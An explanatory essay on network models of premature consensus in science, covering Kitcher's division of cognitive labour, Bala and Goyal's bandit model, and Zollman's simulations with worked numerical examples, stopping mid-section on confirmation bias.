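# Network models of premature consensus in research communities

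## Why a research community can settle too early

Network epistemology studies how the pattern of communication in a group affects what its members believe. Much of it concerns premature consensus, in which a research community agrees on the worse of two theories before anyone has tested the better one enough. The formal study of learning in networks began in economics, sociology and organisational science. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agent-Based Modeling in the Philosophy of Science* (2023), it reached philosophy with simulations published in 2007 by Kevin Zollman, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University. His simulated researchers could settle on the wrong theory even though they were honest and reasoned well. In some conditions they did so more often when everyone saw everyone else's results than when each saw the results of only a few others, although the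 groups with fewer connections took longer to agree.

Philosophers had noticed the puzzle behind these simulations earlier. If all the researchers in a field have the same evidence and judge it by the same standard, they will agree on which theory looks best. If each of them then works on that theory, its rivals go untested, even if they looked almost as good.

### Good choices that add up badly

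Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, illustrated the puzzle with an imagined version of the choice chemists faced in 1787 between the old phlogiston theory of combustion and Antoine Lavoisier's new chemistry. Just before noon on 23 April, the evidence favours phlogiston by 0.51 to 0.49. At noon, an experiment by Lavoisier reverses the numbers. If the chemists are all rational, they all accept phlogiston that morning and switch to Lavoisier's theory as soon as the news has spread. Kitcher thinks such a community is badly run, because anyone directing the science would have wanted people working on both theories, both before and after the experiment.

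His other example lends itself to arithmetic. Chemists want to find the structure of a very important molecule, and they can use either X-ray crystallography or guesswork with toy models. Each method has a ceiling, which is the chance that it would work with unlimited labour. In the simplest version the first few workers bring most of the gain, so that *n* chemists on a method succeed with probability

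*p*(1 − e^(−*kn*)),

where *p* is the ceiling and *k* measures how quickly the method responds to labour. Kitcher also assumes, to keep the algebra short, that the two methods cannot both succeed, which means that their chances simply add.

He leaves the values open. For example, there might be ten chemists, with a ceiling of 0.5 for crystallography and 0.3 for model-building, and *k* = 1. A chemist working alone has a 32% chance of finding the structure with crystallography and a 19% chance with models, so all ten choose crystallography, and together they have a 50% chance. The first few chemists account for nearly all of that, and the tenth adds less than a hundredth of a percentage point. If five of the ten build models, the chance that somebody finds the structure rises to 79%.

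Telling the chemists what their colleagues are doing does not help as long as each one wants to use the method most likely to yield the answer, because ten crystallographers are still more likely to find it than one model-builder. Under this formula, the community does better to divide whenever ln *p*₁ − ln *p*₂ is smaller than *kN*, where *N* is the number of researchers, *k* is how quickly the methods respond to effort, and *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two ceilings. This condition is met if there are enough researchers, if the methods respond quickly enough, or if the weaker method is not much weaker.

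Theories are harder to treat this way than methods, because a theory can look good and be false. Kitcher gives a simplified version all the same. Let *q*₁ and *q*₂ be the probabilities that each theory is true. If everyone works on the true theory the community gains *u*₁, and if everyone works on the false one it loses the same amount. If the researchers divide and the dispute gets settled, they gain a smaller amount, *u*₂. With enough people to give both theories a full trial, dividing is better when

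*p u*₂ > (*q*₁ − *q*₂)*u*₁,

where *p* is now the chance that a true theory overcomes its current difficulties. At 0.51 against 0.49 the right-hand side is only 0.02*u*₁. Even if a true theory had just an even chance of overcoming its difficulties, the community should divide so long as settling the dispute was worth more than 4% of the best outcome.

Kitcher doubts that separating belief from pursuit is enough to solve the puzzle. He grants that everyone could believe the better-supported theory while some people worked on the other. But a researcher who wants true beliefs for herself has a reason to work on the theory that is probably true, since working out a false one tends to produce more falsehoods. Working on the weaker theory starts to look rational only when she thinks of herself as one member of a group with a common goal.

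### Why a dropped theory tends to stay dropped

So far the cost of uniformity is a wasted opportunity. It gets worse once we ask where evidence comes from.

Researchers face a trade-off between exploration, trying options to learn about them, and exploitation, using the option that now looks best. A doctor looking for a better treatment can refine the one that follows from the dominant account of the disease, or she can try one that follows from a neglected account and will probably fail. Zollman's survey of the field, *Beliefs and Social Networks*, separates problems of this kind from those in which information arrives whatever people believe. When people have to search for information, their beliefs determine what they try, which determines what they learn next. The standard formal version is the bandit problem, in which a person repeatedly chooses among options with unknown success rates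 and gets evidence only about the option chosen.

This makes some mistakes last much longer than others. Suppose the chemists overrate crystallography. They will keep using it, and their opinion of it will fall as disappointing results accumulate. Now suppose they underrate model-building because the first few attempts happened to go badly. They will stop building models, so no new results can raise their opinion. They may return to it if crystallography does badly enough, but if crystallography works tolerably well, they can go on using it indefinitely. More data will not correct this mistake if all of the data concern the method they already use.

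Copernican astronomy is a well-known case in which someone did pursue the neglected option. Thomas Kuhn points out in *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice* that Copernicus's system was no more accurate than Ptolemy's until Kepler drastically revised it, more than sixty years after Copernicus died. Somebody had to do that work before the system's accuracy could justify it. Kuhn argues that if Kepler or someone else had not found other reasons to prefer a sun-centred astronomy, nobody would have made the improvements, and Copernicus's work might have been forgotten.

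One reason researchers don't explore more is that exploration is a public good, as Zollman notes. Whoever tries the option that looks inferior will probably get a worse result, but everyone who sees that result benefits, so each researcher would like a colleague to do it. Many of the models in this literature therefore assume myopic choice, meaning that an agent always pursues the theory that now looks best and never tests another just to learn. This is a strong assumption about scientists, and much of what the models show depends on it.

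### Standards and rewards

Kuhn argued that scientists share criteria for judging theories but not a formula for applying them. The criteria he lists are accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness, which are imprecise and conflict with one another. The oxygen theory accounted for the weights of substances in chemical reactions, while the phlogiston theory could explain why metals resemble one another more than their ores do. Chemists could disagree about which mattered more without breaking any rule of good science. Such disagreements are useful to the community because they put some people on each side while the question is still open. *Science and Rationality for One and All* (Magnus 2014) quotes an earlier remark of Kuhn's that if a few people had not taken up a new approach for "highly individual reasons", it might never have developed far enough to win over the rest.

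Kitcher showed that a community might divide its labour even if its members shared one standard, provided they wanted something besides the truth. Suppose the ten chemists care only about a prize, and everyone using the successful method has an equal chance of winning it. If all ten work on crystallography, each has a 5% chance of the prize, whereas the first to switch to model-building has a 19% chance. Chemists therefore keep switching until six crystallographers remain and nobody gains by moving. The community's chance of finding the structure is then within a fraction of a percentage point of the best it could achieve, even though nobody planned the split.

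This depends on the first defector having a decent chance alone. Some methods yield almost nothing until a critical mass of people works on them, and Kitcher models these with a second formula, an S-shaped curve. Take a hundred chemists with the same two ceilings, and suppose each method needs thirty people to reach its ceiling. Each crystallographer has a 0.5% chance of the prize, and the first to defect would have about 0.1%, so nobody moves, although putting at least thirty people on each method would raise the community's chance from 50% to 80%. Kitcher's remedy is a laboratory head who can take a whole group along. With these numbers, if six people move together, each has a very slightly better chance than by staying.

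Michael Strevens developed the argument about rewards further in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (Strevens 2003). The priority rule gives credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first, and little or nothing to those who come close. Strevens treats the rule as a way to distribute effort among research programmes, and thinks it especially efficient where a second success adds little value to the first. He has since become more guarded. *Herding and the Quest for Credit* (Strevens 2013) examines how the same rule might fail to distribute researchers well.

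Others doubt that the original results are robust. Michael Weisberg, in *Division of Cognitive Labor*, a summary of his research with Ryan Muldoon, reports that slightly weakening two key assumptions qualitatively changes how the models of Kitcher and Strevens behave. Romero (2017), in *Novelty versus Replicability*, objects that the case for the priority rule relies on strong unstated assumptions about whether findings replicate. If many first discoveries are wrong, rewarding speed looks less worthwhile.

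These accounts explain how a community comes to spread its effort, but they don't explain much about how it later comes to agree. In the molecule example, everyone can recognise the right answer on sight. For theories, Kitcher assumes that a theory that overcomes all its difficulties is true, so once both rivals have had a fair chance and only one has succeeded, the dispute ends correctly. He calls this assumption very optimistic, and says in a footnote that a more realistic treatment would follow how the probabilities of the rival theories change over time.

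In the network models, researchers begin without knowing how good each theory is, learn from results that can mislead them, and may agree too soon or fail to agree at all. Such a community needs transient diversity, which means that its members pursue different theories for long enough to test them and then reach agreement. A permanent split would also be a failure, because some researchers would keep working on the worse theory after the evidence had become clear.

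### Networks

In this literature, a network is a set of agents and the links between them. An agent usually stands for one researcher, and a link lets two researchers learn each other's results. The density of a network is the share of possible links that exist. Ten researchers, for example, have 45 possible links between them.

Three simple shapes recur:

- In a **cycle** each agent has links to two neighbours. Ten agents have ten links, a density of 0.22.
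- A **wheel** is a cycle plus a central agent who has links to everyone. Nine agents on the rim and one at the hub have 18 links, a density of 0.40.
- In a **complete network** everyone has a link to everyone. Ten agents have all 45 links, a density of 1.

Density depends on a network's size as well as its shape. A cycle of a hundred agents has a density of only 0.02, though each agent still has two neighbours, while a complete network has a density of 1 at any size. Density also doesn't measure how evenly connections are distributed among agents. In the ten-person wheel, the agent at the hub sees the results of all nine others, and each agent on the rim sees the results of three, so an unlucky experiment at the hub misleads more people than the same experiment on the rim.

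Information can spread too quickly or too slowly through a research community. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, a misleading early result that spreads quickly can draw everyone to one theory and end the search for a better one. If information spreads slowly, part of the community may find the right answer long before the rest hear of it. It is hard to work out by reflection alone which danger is greater in a given case, because each agent's choices change the evidence her neighbours see, and their choices change the evidence she sees.

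### What a simulation can establish

Researchers study premature consensus with agent-based models, which are simulations of many individuals following simple rules. The modeller decides how agents revise their opinions, how they choose what to work on and who sees whose results, then runs the simulation many times and counts how often the group ends up on the better theory. Changing one setting while holding the rest fixed isolates its effect. Zollman points out that this is rarely possible in experiments with people. An experimenter cannot, for example, rearrange the contacts of ten thousand scientists or have volunteers switch off their confirmation bias.

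If simulated researchers who are honest, competent and well informed still settle on the worse theory, then the model's rules are sufficient to produce that outcome, and bias and misconduct are not necessary for it. This finding about what is possible counts against the natural assumption that more communication between good researchers always helps. Joshua Epstein, an early advocate of such simulations in social science, summed up the method's standard as "If you didn't grow it, you didn't explain its emergence," meaning that an explanation must show how the outcome can arise from the model's rules.

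Reproducing a pattern in a simulation does not show that the same process produced it in a real field. Researchers might all pursue one theory because funders pay for nothing else, or because it is in fact the best. From the outside, either case would look the same as a lock-in caused by too much shared information. Šešelja, in *Exploring Scientific Inquiry via Agent-Based Modeling*, classes most models of scientific inquiry as theoretical abstractions with a primarily exploratory function. They were not built to represent a particular discipline, so their numerical results are not estimates for one.

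To argue that this mechanism operates in a particular community, one needs evidence about who sees whose results there, whether people abandon a line of work when it looks slightly worse, and whether evidence about it then stops arriving. Zollman says researchers can test a model's assumptions about individuals, for example by asking whether people revise their opinions as the agents do, or its predictions about the group, for example by comparing how often differently connected groups find the right answer. A model can predict the group's behaviour correctly even if it misdescribes the members. Some of this testing has been done, but Zollman says that modellers still have to rely on a best guess for many processes, and that many of the large-scale predictions remain untested.

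## The bandit model and how a dense network abandons the better theory

The economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal devised the model that Zollman later brought into philosophy. They wanted to know how people judge something new, such as a crop, when they can watch their neighbours as well as try it themselves. *Learning from Neighbours* (Bala and Goyal, 1998) describes a network of agents who repeatedly face the same choice. Each agent sees how her own and her neighbours' choices turned out, revises her beliefs, and then picks whatever looks best.

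Bala and Goyal's agents learn from their neighbours' results but infer nothing from their neighbours' choices. If a neighbour sticks with a method that they have just seen fail, they don't consider that she may have seen better results elsewhere, as a person might. Fully rational agents would have to work out what everyone else had seen and was planning, which would make the model very hard to analyse.

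They prove that in a connected network, where a chain of links joins any two agents, everyone gets the same average payoff in the long run. If one agent did better indefinitely, her neighbours would notice and switch, and then so would their neighbours. Everyone therefore ends up choosing the same option, unless two options are equally good. A permanent split between a better theory and a worse one cannot happen in this model, but everyone can still end up with the worse one.

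### The royal family

*Learning from Neighbors* (Bala and Goyal 1996), the working paper that preceded the article, gives an example in which extra links make a society worse off. Infinitely many agents stand in a line, and each sees the results of its two neighbours. Each agent can use a familiar method, which succeeds half the time, or a new one, which succeeds at a rate π above one half. But the agents know only that the new method's rate is either π or 1 − π. They all start out mildly in favour of the new method, so everyone tries it in the first round.

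If each agent sees only her own results and those of the two agents beside her, the society settles on the new method with probability 1. This changes if we add five agents whom everyone can see, which Bala and Goyal call the Royal Family. If the new method succeeds with probability π, all five fail on their first attempt with probability (1 − π)⁵. Each agent then sees those five failures and at most three successes, her own and her two neighbors'. The surplus of at least two failures is enough to overturn a mild starting preference for the new method. Everyone goes back to the familiar method, and evidence about the new one stops arriving.

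If π is 0.6, this can happen to agents who start out between 50% and 69% confident in the new method, and all five royals' trials fail about 1% of the time. About 60% of the infinitely many other trials in that first round succeed. The agents have together produced more than enough evidence to settle the question, but each has seen at most eight results.

The line is safe without the royals because agents who are far apart see entirely different results. Bala and Goyal call two agents locally independent if their neighbourhoods do not overlap. An agent who starts out sufficiently confident in the better method has some chance, λ, of never seeing a run of results bad enough to put her off. If there are *m* such agents, all locally independent, the chance that they all give up is at most (1 − λ)^*m*, which shrinks towards zero as *m* grows. One persistent agent is enough, because by the earlier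 theorem the rest eventually join her. Once everyone watches the same five people, no two agents are locally independent, so the argument no longer applies. The royals are as competent as anyone else, but everyone sees their results, so their bad luck does more damage.

Links between people can also eliminate a theory that is as good as its rival. Bala and Goyal considered two groups that start out using different methods, which are equally good, though neither group knows this. If everyone can see everyone's results, the whole society is certain to settle on one method. If few enough people can see the other group's results, both methods may survive indefinitely, because even those people get most of their evidence from their own group. So in a densely connected group, universal use of one method is weak evidence that it is the better one.

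A real field has a finite number of researchers, and Bala and Goyal point out that the risk never disappears completely in a finite group, because everybody could have a long enough run of failures at the same time. In their simulations of agents arranged in a circle, the chance of this fell quickly as the circle grew. But their theorems give little indication of how much the pattern of links matters in a group of six or ten, a question Zollman took up.

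### Zollman's first model

Zollman (2007), in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, applied the two-method version of the model to scientists choosing between theories. Theory A is established, and everyone knows that it succeeds with probability 0.5. Theory B is new, and its success rate is either 0.5 + *e* or 0.5 − *e*. Each agent has a credence that B is the better theory, meaning a degree of belief between 0 and 1. The simulation then runs as follows:

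1. Each agent starts with a random credence.
2. Every agent whose credence is above 0.5 tests B a fixed number of times, *n*. Everyone else uses A.
3. Each agent shares her results with her neighbours.
4. Each agent updates her credence by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, using her own results and her neighbours'.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until nobody is testing B or everybody is nearly certain that B is better.

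The update is easiest to follow in odds, which are the credence divided by one minus the credence. A credence of 0.6, for example, is odds of 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. Each success with B multiplies the odds by (0.5 + *e*)/(0.5 − *e*), and each failure divides them by the same number. If we call that number *r*, then *k* successes in *n* tests multiply the odds by

*r*^(2*k* − *n*).

The exponent is the number of successes minus the number of failures, so the order in which they came makes no difference.

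The agents learn nothing from using A, since they already know how often it succeeds. Once every credence has fallen below 0.5, no one tests B, so the credences never change again. Agents who wrongly favour B keep testing it and so correct their mistake, which means the only permanent error is to give up on B when B is better.

### Four researchers and thirty tests

In this example, *e* = 0.1, so B succeeds either 60% or 40% of the time and *r* is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. Four agents start with credences of 0.45, 0.55, 0.60 and 0.65. Agent 1 uses A. The other three test B ten times each and get 3, 5 and 6 successes. The cycle links the agents in the order 1-2-3-4-1, so agent 4's neighbours are agents 3 and 1.

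| Agent | Starting credence | Successes in ten tests of B | Credence after one round, complete network | Credence after one round, cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | no tests | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 3 | 0.35 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 5 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.65 | 6 | 0.45 | 0.81 |

In the complete network, everyone sees all thirty tests, with 14 successes and 16 failures. Everyone's odds therefore fall by a factor of 1.5², or 2.25. Even agent 4, the most optimistic, drops from odds of 1.86 to 0.83, a credence of 0.45. All four agents now prefer A and abandon B permanently.

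In the cycle, agent 4 does not see agent 2's three successes in ten. She sees her own six successes and agent 3's five, for a total of 11 successes and 9 failures, so her odds rise by a factor of 2.25, to 4.18. She goes on testing B while the other three use A.

Suppose B is better and every set of ten tests from now on yields six successes, the average for a theory with a 60% success rate. After the second round agent 3, who can see agent 4's results, is back at 0.60 and starts testing B again. Agent 1 joins them after the third round, and agent 2 after the fourth. If B is worse and each set yields four successes, agent 4 falls back to 0.65 after the second round and to 0.45 after the third, and then she gives up too. Because she persisted, the group ran twenty more tests of the worse theory.

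Agent 4 does not reason better than the others, and the thirty tests taken together do not justify her increased confidence. If B is better, agent 2 also ends the first round with a less accurate belief in the cycle than in the complete network, because she sees her own poor results but not agent 4's good ones. Having less information makes some individuals' beliefs less accurate, but the group benefits because its members are wrong in different ways and one of them keeps producing evidence.

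This example depends on a particular run of luck. If B is better, three agents testing it ten times each will get 14 successes or fewer about 10% of the time. With these starting credences, any such total makes every agent in the complete network drop B in the first round. In the cycle, all the agents drop B in the first round only if none of them sees encouraging results in its own neighbourhood, which happens about 3% of the time. Both groups can still abandon B later, so these are not their overall failure rates, but they give an idea of how much protection two missing links can provide.

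### Speed and reliability

Links carry good results as well as bad ones, and a group with fewer links takes longer to agree. In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, Zollman reports a robust trade-off between a community's reliability and its speed in reaching the right answer.

Reliability can differ substantially between networks when the theories are hard to tell apart. With ten agents, 1,000 tests per agent in each round and *e* = 0.001, simulated groups end up on the better theory about 89% of the time in the complete network and about 97% in the cycle.

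A rough calculation shows how much more slowly agents learn in the cycle than in the complete network. With *e* = 0.001, an agent who starts out undecided needs on average about 574 sets of 1,000 tests before she is 99% confident that B is better. If all ten agents are testing B, each agent in the complete network sees ten sets a round and reaches that confidence in about 57 rounds. An agent in the cycle sees three sets a round, her own and her two neighbours', and needs about 191 rounds. This leaves out the time it takes for results favouring B to travel round the cycle to agents who are still using A, so if anything it understates the delay.

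The extra evidence in the complete network hurts partly because a misleading total, one with more failures than successes even though B is better, lowers everybody's credence at once. If that happens early, when few agents are far above 0.5, there may be nobody left to test B. Misleading totals are slightly less common in the complete network than in the cycle, because pooling makes the evidence better on average. With the same numbers, the ten sets of results an agent sees in a given round of the complete network are misleading about 42% of the time, compared with about 45% for the three sets she would see in the cycle.

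The links are most harmful near the beginning. Once the agents have seen a lot of evidence in B's favour, one bad round is not enough to put them off, and sharing everything mostly just saves time.

Whether the extra reliability is worth the delay depends on how much harm the delay does, which the model does not include. Doctors who have to choose a treatment this year may do better with the faster network, even though it is more likely to settle on the wrong treatment. Researchers whose question can wait for decades have more reason to prefer the slower network.

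### When neither success rate is known

In the first model, everyone knows exactly how good theory A is, so no result can make A look worse. In real science, results can also count against the dominant theory. *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (Zollman 2009, in print 2010) drops this assumption. Its agents know neither theory's success rate, and each rate can be anything between 0 and 1.

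An agent now needs more than a single credence. For each theory she has a spread of belief over all the possible success rates, which Zollman represents with a beta distribution. This is a curve with two positive parameters, α and β. Its height at a possible success rate *u* is

*f*(*u*) = *u*^(α − 1) (1 − *u*)^(β − 1) / *c*,

where *c* is whatever constant makes the total probability equal 1. The mean of the distribution, α/(α + β), is the agent's estimate of how often the theory succeeds.

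Beta distributions are convenient because updating them takes only addition. If the agent sees *s* successes in *n* trials, α becomes α + *s* and β becomes β + *n* − *s*. Her new estimate is then

(α + *s*)/(α + β + *n*).

The starting parameters work like successes and failures she has already seen. If she starts with α = 1 and β = 3, her estimate is 0.25, and eight successes in twelve trials raise it to 9/16, or about 0.56. As she collects more data, the starting parameters matter less, and her estimate for any theory she keeps testing approaches that theory's true success rate.

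The problem again comes from theories that a learner doesn't keep testing. Zollman gives the case of a single learner who estimates one method's success rate at 0.25 and another's at 0.75, when the true rates are 0.8 and 0.75. She uses the second method, and since her estimate of its success rate is correct, the results give her no reason to switch.

In this model, agents can misjudge either theory, and they can return to one they have dropped. When everyone abandons the better theory, their estimates of it stop changing, while their estimates of the worse theory move towards its true success rate. If all their estimates of the better theory are below that rate, the agents will probably never return to it. A bad enough run with the worse theory could bring them back, but the more data they have about it, the less a bad run changes their estimates.

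Zollman set the success rates at 0.5 and 0.499. In each round, every agent picks the theory with the higher estimate and tries it 1,000 times. The number of successes in 1,000 tries typically differs from its average by about 16, while the two theories' averages differ by only one. An agent's first 1,000 tries of the better theory will produce a success rate below 0.499 about 46% of the time, so ordinary bad luck can leave an estimate stuck too low.

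The starting values of α and β are random numbers between 0 and 4. Zollman chose this range so that the agents' initial opinions would not outweigh the result of even one experiment. Together the two parameters count for at most eight imaginary tries, while an experiment has 1,000 real ones. The agents are therefore very open to changing their minds. Zollman found that much stronger starting beliefs change how the networks compare.

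Zollman ran each simulation for 10,000 rounds and counted a group as successful if every member was then using the better theory. The cycle succeeded most often, followed by the wheel and then the complete network. He cautions against making much of the size of the gaps, which changes with the difference between the two success rates, but reports that the order stayed the same when he varied that difference. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, by Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), found that the advantage of sparse networks is not robust across the model's settings.

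The three networks differ in more than density. In the wheel, for example, everyone sees one agent's results, as with Bala and Goyal's royals. To check whether density itself mattered, Zollman simulated every possible network of up to six agents and compared their density with their success rates. Denser networks did worse on average, though a particular dense network may still do better than a particular sparse one. The search also covered only very small groups. Six agents have 15 possible links and so can be connected in 32,768 ways, many of which are the same network with the agents renumbered. For ten agents the number is about 35 trillion, which is too many to simulate.

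Zollman also tracked how varied the agents' choices were over time. In the complete network, the variety disappeared so fast that the network's line is almost invisible on his graph. It lasted much longer in the cycle and the wheel. This fits the explanation from the four-agent example that a sparse network helps by keeping someone working on the less popular theory while there is still little evidence.

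### What the result depends on

The most important assumption is that the agents learn about a theory only by using it. Zollman says the problem could not arise if the evidence did not depend on what the scientists chose to do. In the four-agent example, suppose that a hospital kept treating patients with B and publishing the outcomes whatever the researchers believed. The agents in the complete network would still turn against B after the first round, but they would soon turn back, and from then on their extra links would be an advantage. Whether the model applies to a field therefore depends partly on whether work on the popular theory also produces evidence about its rival. Where a single experiment tests both, an early consensus is much less dangerous.

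Myopic choice is nearly as important. After the first round in the complete network, agent 4's credence is 0.45. If she ran one more set of ten tests on B and got the expected six successes, her credence would return to 0.65 and she would keep testing B. Anyone in the group could rescue B with ten more tests, and B looks only slightly worse than A, but the model's rules forbid testing it. Real researchers are surely curious enough to run such tests at least some of the time.

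Zollman still thinks the assumption is closer to how scientists actually choose what to pursue, and he points out that tenure, promotion and grants reward present success. He adds that selfish researchers who each left the exploring to someone else would behave much like myopic ones. Even a reader who finds the assumption unreasonable, he says, can use it as a baseline for measuring what happens as scientists come to care more about the future. The argument from rewards is plausible for a choice that commits someone to years of work, but less convincing for a quick side project, which a researcher can do without giving up anything her career depends on.

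The agents do not learn from one another's choices, an assumption that goes back to Bala and Goyal and matters more in the sparse network. In the cycle, agent 3 has seen every test of B and concluded that A is better. She then sees agent 4 continue with B. If she reasoned about that choice, she might guess that agent 4 had not seen agent 2's results. In a larger network, she might just as reasonably guess that a neighbour knew of good results she had missed. It is hard to say in general whether such reasoning would speed up agreement on the right theory or spread mistakes faster.

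The models also assume that each theory has a fixed success rate and that each attempt is independent of the last. Zollman acknowledges that real theories do not quite fit this assumption. A theory might have only a limited number of good applications, so that every success leaves fewer to find, or one success might make others possible. He argues that the assumption is often close enough, for instance when the number of possible applications is very large. The case where one success leads to others seems more worrying for a neglected theory. If theories improve as people work on them, the popular one will keep getting better while its rival does not, and it will become harder over time to compare them fairly.

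Finally, the effect depends on the theories being hard to tell apart. Zollman now describes a bandit problem as difficult when the options have very similar payoffs or highly variable results, and says that keeping a variety of approaches going has little benefit in easy problems. In the 2010 simulations, a group that settles on the worse theory averages one fewer success per thousand attempts. If successes are all that matters, this loss is small, and waiting a long time to avoid it could easily lose more successes than it gains. The case for sparse networks is stronger when theories with similar early results would eventually differ greatly in value, but these models do not represent that situation because their success rates are fixed.

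## Ways to keep rival theories alive, and what each costs

A sparse network protects a community from premature consensus because it keeps somebody working on the theory that looks worse. In models, stubbornness, deliberate exploration, confirmation bias, distrust and even injustice can also produce this transient diversity, but each has drawbacks.

The harder the theories are to tell apart, the longer the diversity needs to last. In Zollman's 2010 simulations, the two theories have success rates of 0.5 and 0.499. At those rates, each theory needs about 1.35 million tries, or 1,350 of the agents' 1,000-try experiments, before the better one has a 95% chance of having the better record. Three researchers would take 450 rounds to run that many experiments on one theory. A group that drops one of the theories in the first few rounds has run far fewer.

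But diversity can also last too long. If one medical treatment had a success rate ten percentage points higher than another's, and doctors kept prescribing the worse one after the evidence was clear, treatment would fail for ten more patients in every hundred.

Zollman measured diversity by the variance of the agents' choices in each round. If three of seven agents use one theory and four use the other, the variance is 3/7 × 4/7, or about 0.24. In a successful group, it stays above zero for a while and then falls to zero as everyone comes to agree. But the variance is zero whether they agree on the right theory or the wrong one, so he also had to count how often groups ended up on the better theory.

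Wu and O'Connor (2022), in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, compare the mechanisms modellers have proposed. They find that mechanisms that make correct agreement more likely generally also delay it, and that none keeps exploration at exactly the best level. A stubborn researcher, for example, can remain stubborn long after her colleagues have answered the question.

### Stubborn starting beliefs

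Karl Popper wrote that "a limited amount of dogmatism is necessary for progress", because nobody discovers the strengths of a theory that nobody defends. This is simple to test in Zollman's second model, where an agent who starts with more imaginary successes (α) and failures (β) needs more evidence to shift her beliefs.

For example, two agents might both underestimate the better theory. One starts with α = 2 and β = 5, the other with α = 2,000 and β = 5,000, so both put its success rate at about 0.29. Its real rate is 0.5, and both agents correctly put the rival theory's rate at 0.499. If the better theory succeeds in half of its tries, the first agent changes her mind after about 1,500 tries, so two experiments are enough. The second needs about 1.5 million tries, or nearly 1,500 experiments.

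Zollman ran groups of seven agents in a cycle, a wheel and a complete network, and made the agents more stubborn by gradually raising the maximum value of α and β. Up to a maximum of about 1,000, the results resembled those for his original maximum of 4, with the cycle the most reliable and the complete network the least. At around 3,000, the three networks were almost equally reliable. At still higher values the ranking reversed, and the complete network was by far the most reliable. Its reliability improved as the agents became more stubborn, while that of the sparser networks declined.

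The complete network improves because stubborn agents don't abandon a theory after one bad round. Everyone still sees every result, so evidence strong enough to change minds reaches the whole group. In the cycle, the same stubbornness can make learning far too slow. If all six of her colleagues were testing the better theory, the stubborn agent above would switch to it after about 250 rounds in the complete network. In the cycle she sees only two of them, so it would take about 750. Her neighbours may be just as hard to persuade, in which case the delays add up as the evidence spreads around the cycle.

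Many of the sparse, stubborn groups had not agreed on any theory by Zollman's cutoff of 10,000 rounds. He counts these as failures because he considers 10,000 rounds of experiments already extreme. That seems fair for most sciences, but part of the reversal depends on the cutoff, since some of those groups might eventually have agreed on the better theory.

Stubbornness and sparse networks are therefore substitutes. Either can keep a theory alive long enough, but together they keep it alive too long. Zollman describes the region around 3,000, where the networks perform about equally well, as a low-risk position. Groups there are slightly less reliable than the best groups at either extreme, but it hardly matters how their members are connected. This might suit a community that has no good way to tell how connected it is.

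Stubbornness also helps only if people start out with different opinions. If all seven agents were firmly convinced that the better theory succeeds 29% of the time and the worse one 60%, nobody would test the better theory. As results came in, their estimate for the worse theory would fall towards 49.9%, which is still well above 29%. A community whose members trained in the same place and absorbed the same opinions could be very stubborn without being diverse.

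### Deliberate exploration and who pays for it

A more direct remedy is for researchers to test theories they think are worse. In *Conservatism and the Scientific State of Nature*, Kummerfeld and Zollman (2016) simulate scientists who sometimes do this instead of always testing the theory that currently looks best. This exploration preserved diversity and improved the community's performance, but *In Epistemic Networks Is Less Really More?* reports that these results, like Zollman's earlier ones, are sensitive to the model's settings.

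A standard statistical rule of this kind is to use the option that looks best most of the time and pick another with some small probability, often written ε. Suppose that ten researchers share all their results, and that theory A succeeds half the time and theory B 50.1% of the time. After some bad luck with B, everyone's credence that B is the better theory has dropped to 0.4. Myopic researchers, who always test the theory that looks better, would never test B again. If each of them instead tests B in 1% of rounds, the group runs about one experiment on B every ten rounds. It takes about 51 experiments with average results to bring everyone back to 0.5, or roughly 500 rounds. If each researcher tests B in 10% of rounds, it takes roughly 50 rounds.

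If B is worse, those experiments are wasted, and a group that explores at a constant rate never stops running them. Some versions of the rule therefore lower ε as evidence accumulates, so that exploration fades as the question gets settled, which is what transient diversity requires. Stubbornness also gives way to evidence eventually, but no one can set the rate at which it does.

It is hard to get researchers to test the less popular theory. Suppose a researcher gives up *c* to run an experiment on it, and the result is worth *v* to each of the ten people who see it, including the researcher. The group gains if 10*v* is greater than *c*, but the researcher gains only if *v* is greater than *c*. When *c* is between *v* and 10*v*, the group should want the experiment, but no self-interested member will run it. Kummerfeld and Zollman conclude that scientists left to themselves, in what they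 call the scientific state of nature, will explore too little.

The computer science paper *Quantifying the Burden of Exploration and the Unfairness of Free Riding* (2018) compares learners who explore for themselves with free riders. It measures each learner's regret, the total payoff she loses by not having used the best option from the start. A learner who relies on her own experience and wants to keep her regret low must keep trying every option, and the number of tries must grow at least in proportion to the logarithm of time. This minimum roughly doubles between her thousandth choice and her millionth. A free rider who watches such a learner can, under fairly mild conditions, keep her own total regret below a fixed limit however long the process lasts.

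Free riding gets harder when the best option varies with circumstances, as the best drug may vary from patient to patient. A free rider can then do much better than the explorers only by knowing both the circumstances and the results of the other learners' choices. Scientists who publish their data in full supply this information. Openness makes science more useful to everyone, but it also makes it easier to leave risky experiments to others.

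These calculations leave out the hope of credit, which drew some of Kitcher's chemists to the less popular method. But that hope does little to attract scientists to a theory that will probably fail, or to one that needs years of unrewarding work before anybody can tell whether it will succeed. Kummerfeld and Zollman argue that in some situations, encouraging unpopular and risky science would improve the outcome.

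Agreement among researchers matters less if they explore, because what they test no longer depends entirely on what they believe. *The Mix Matters*, which uses a bandit model to study disagreement between peers, similarly argues that moving one's beliefs toward those of peers who disagree may or may not hinder inquiry, depending on how norms for belief interact with norms for inquiry.

### Resisting unwelcome evidence

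Researchers who don't explore on purpose may do it by accident, because they refuse to believe that their favourite theory is failing. Gabriel and O’Connor (2024), in *Can Confirmation Bias Improve Group Learning?*, added this to Zollman's second model. When an agent receives a colleague's results, she works out how probable they were given her current beliefs. If this probability is λ, she accepts the results with probability

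λ^*t*,

where *t* is her intolerance. At *t* = 0 she accepts everything. If she thought the results had a 5% chance of occurring, she accepts them 22% of the time at *t* = 0.5 and 5% of the time at *t* = 1. She updates by Bayes' rule on whatever she accepts, and she always accepts her own results.

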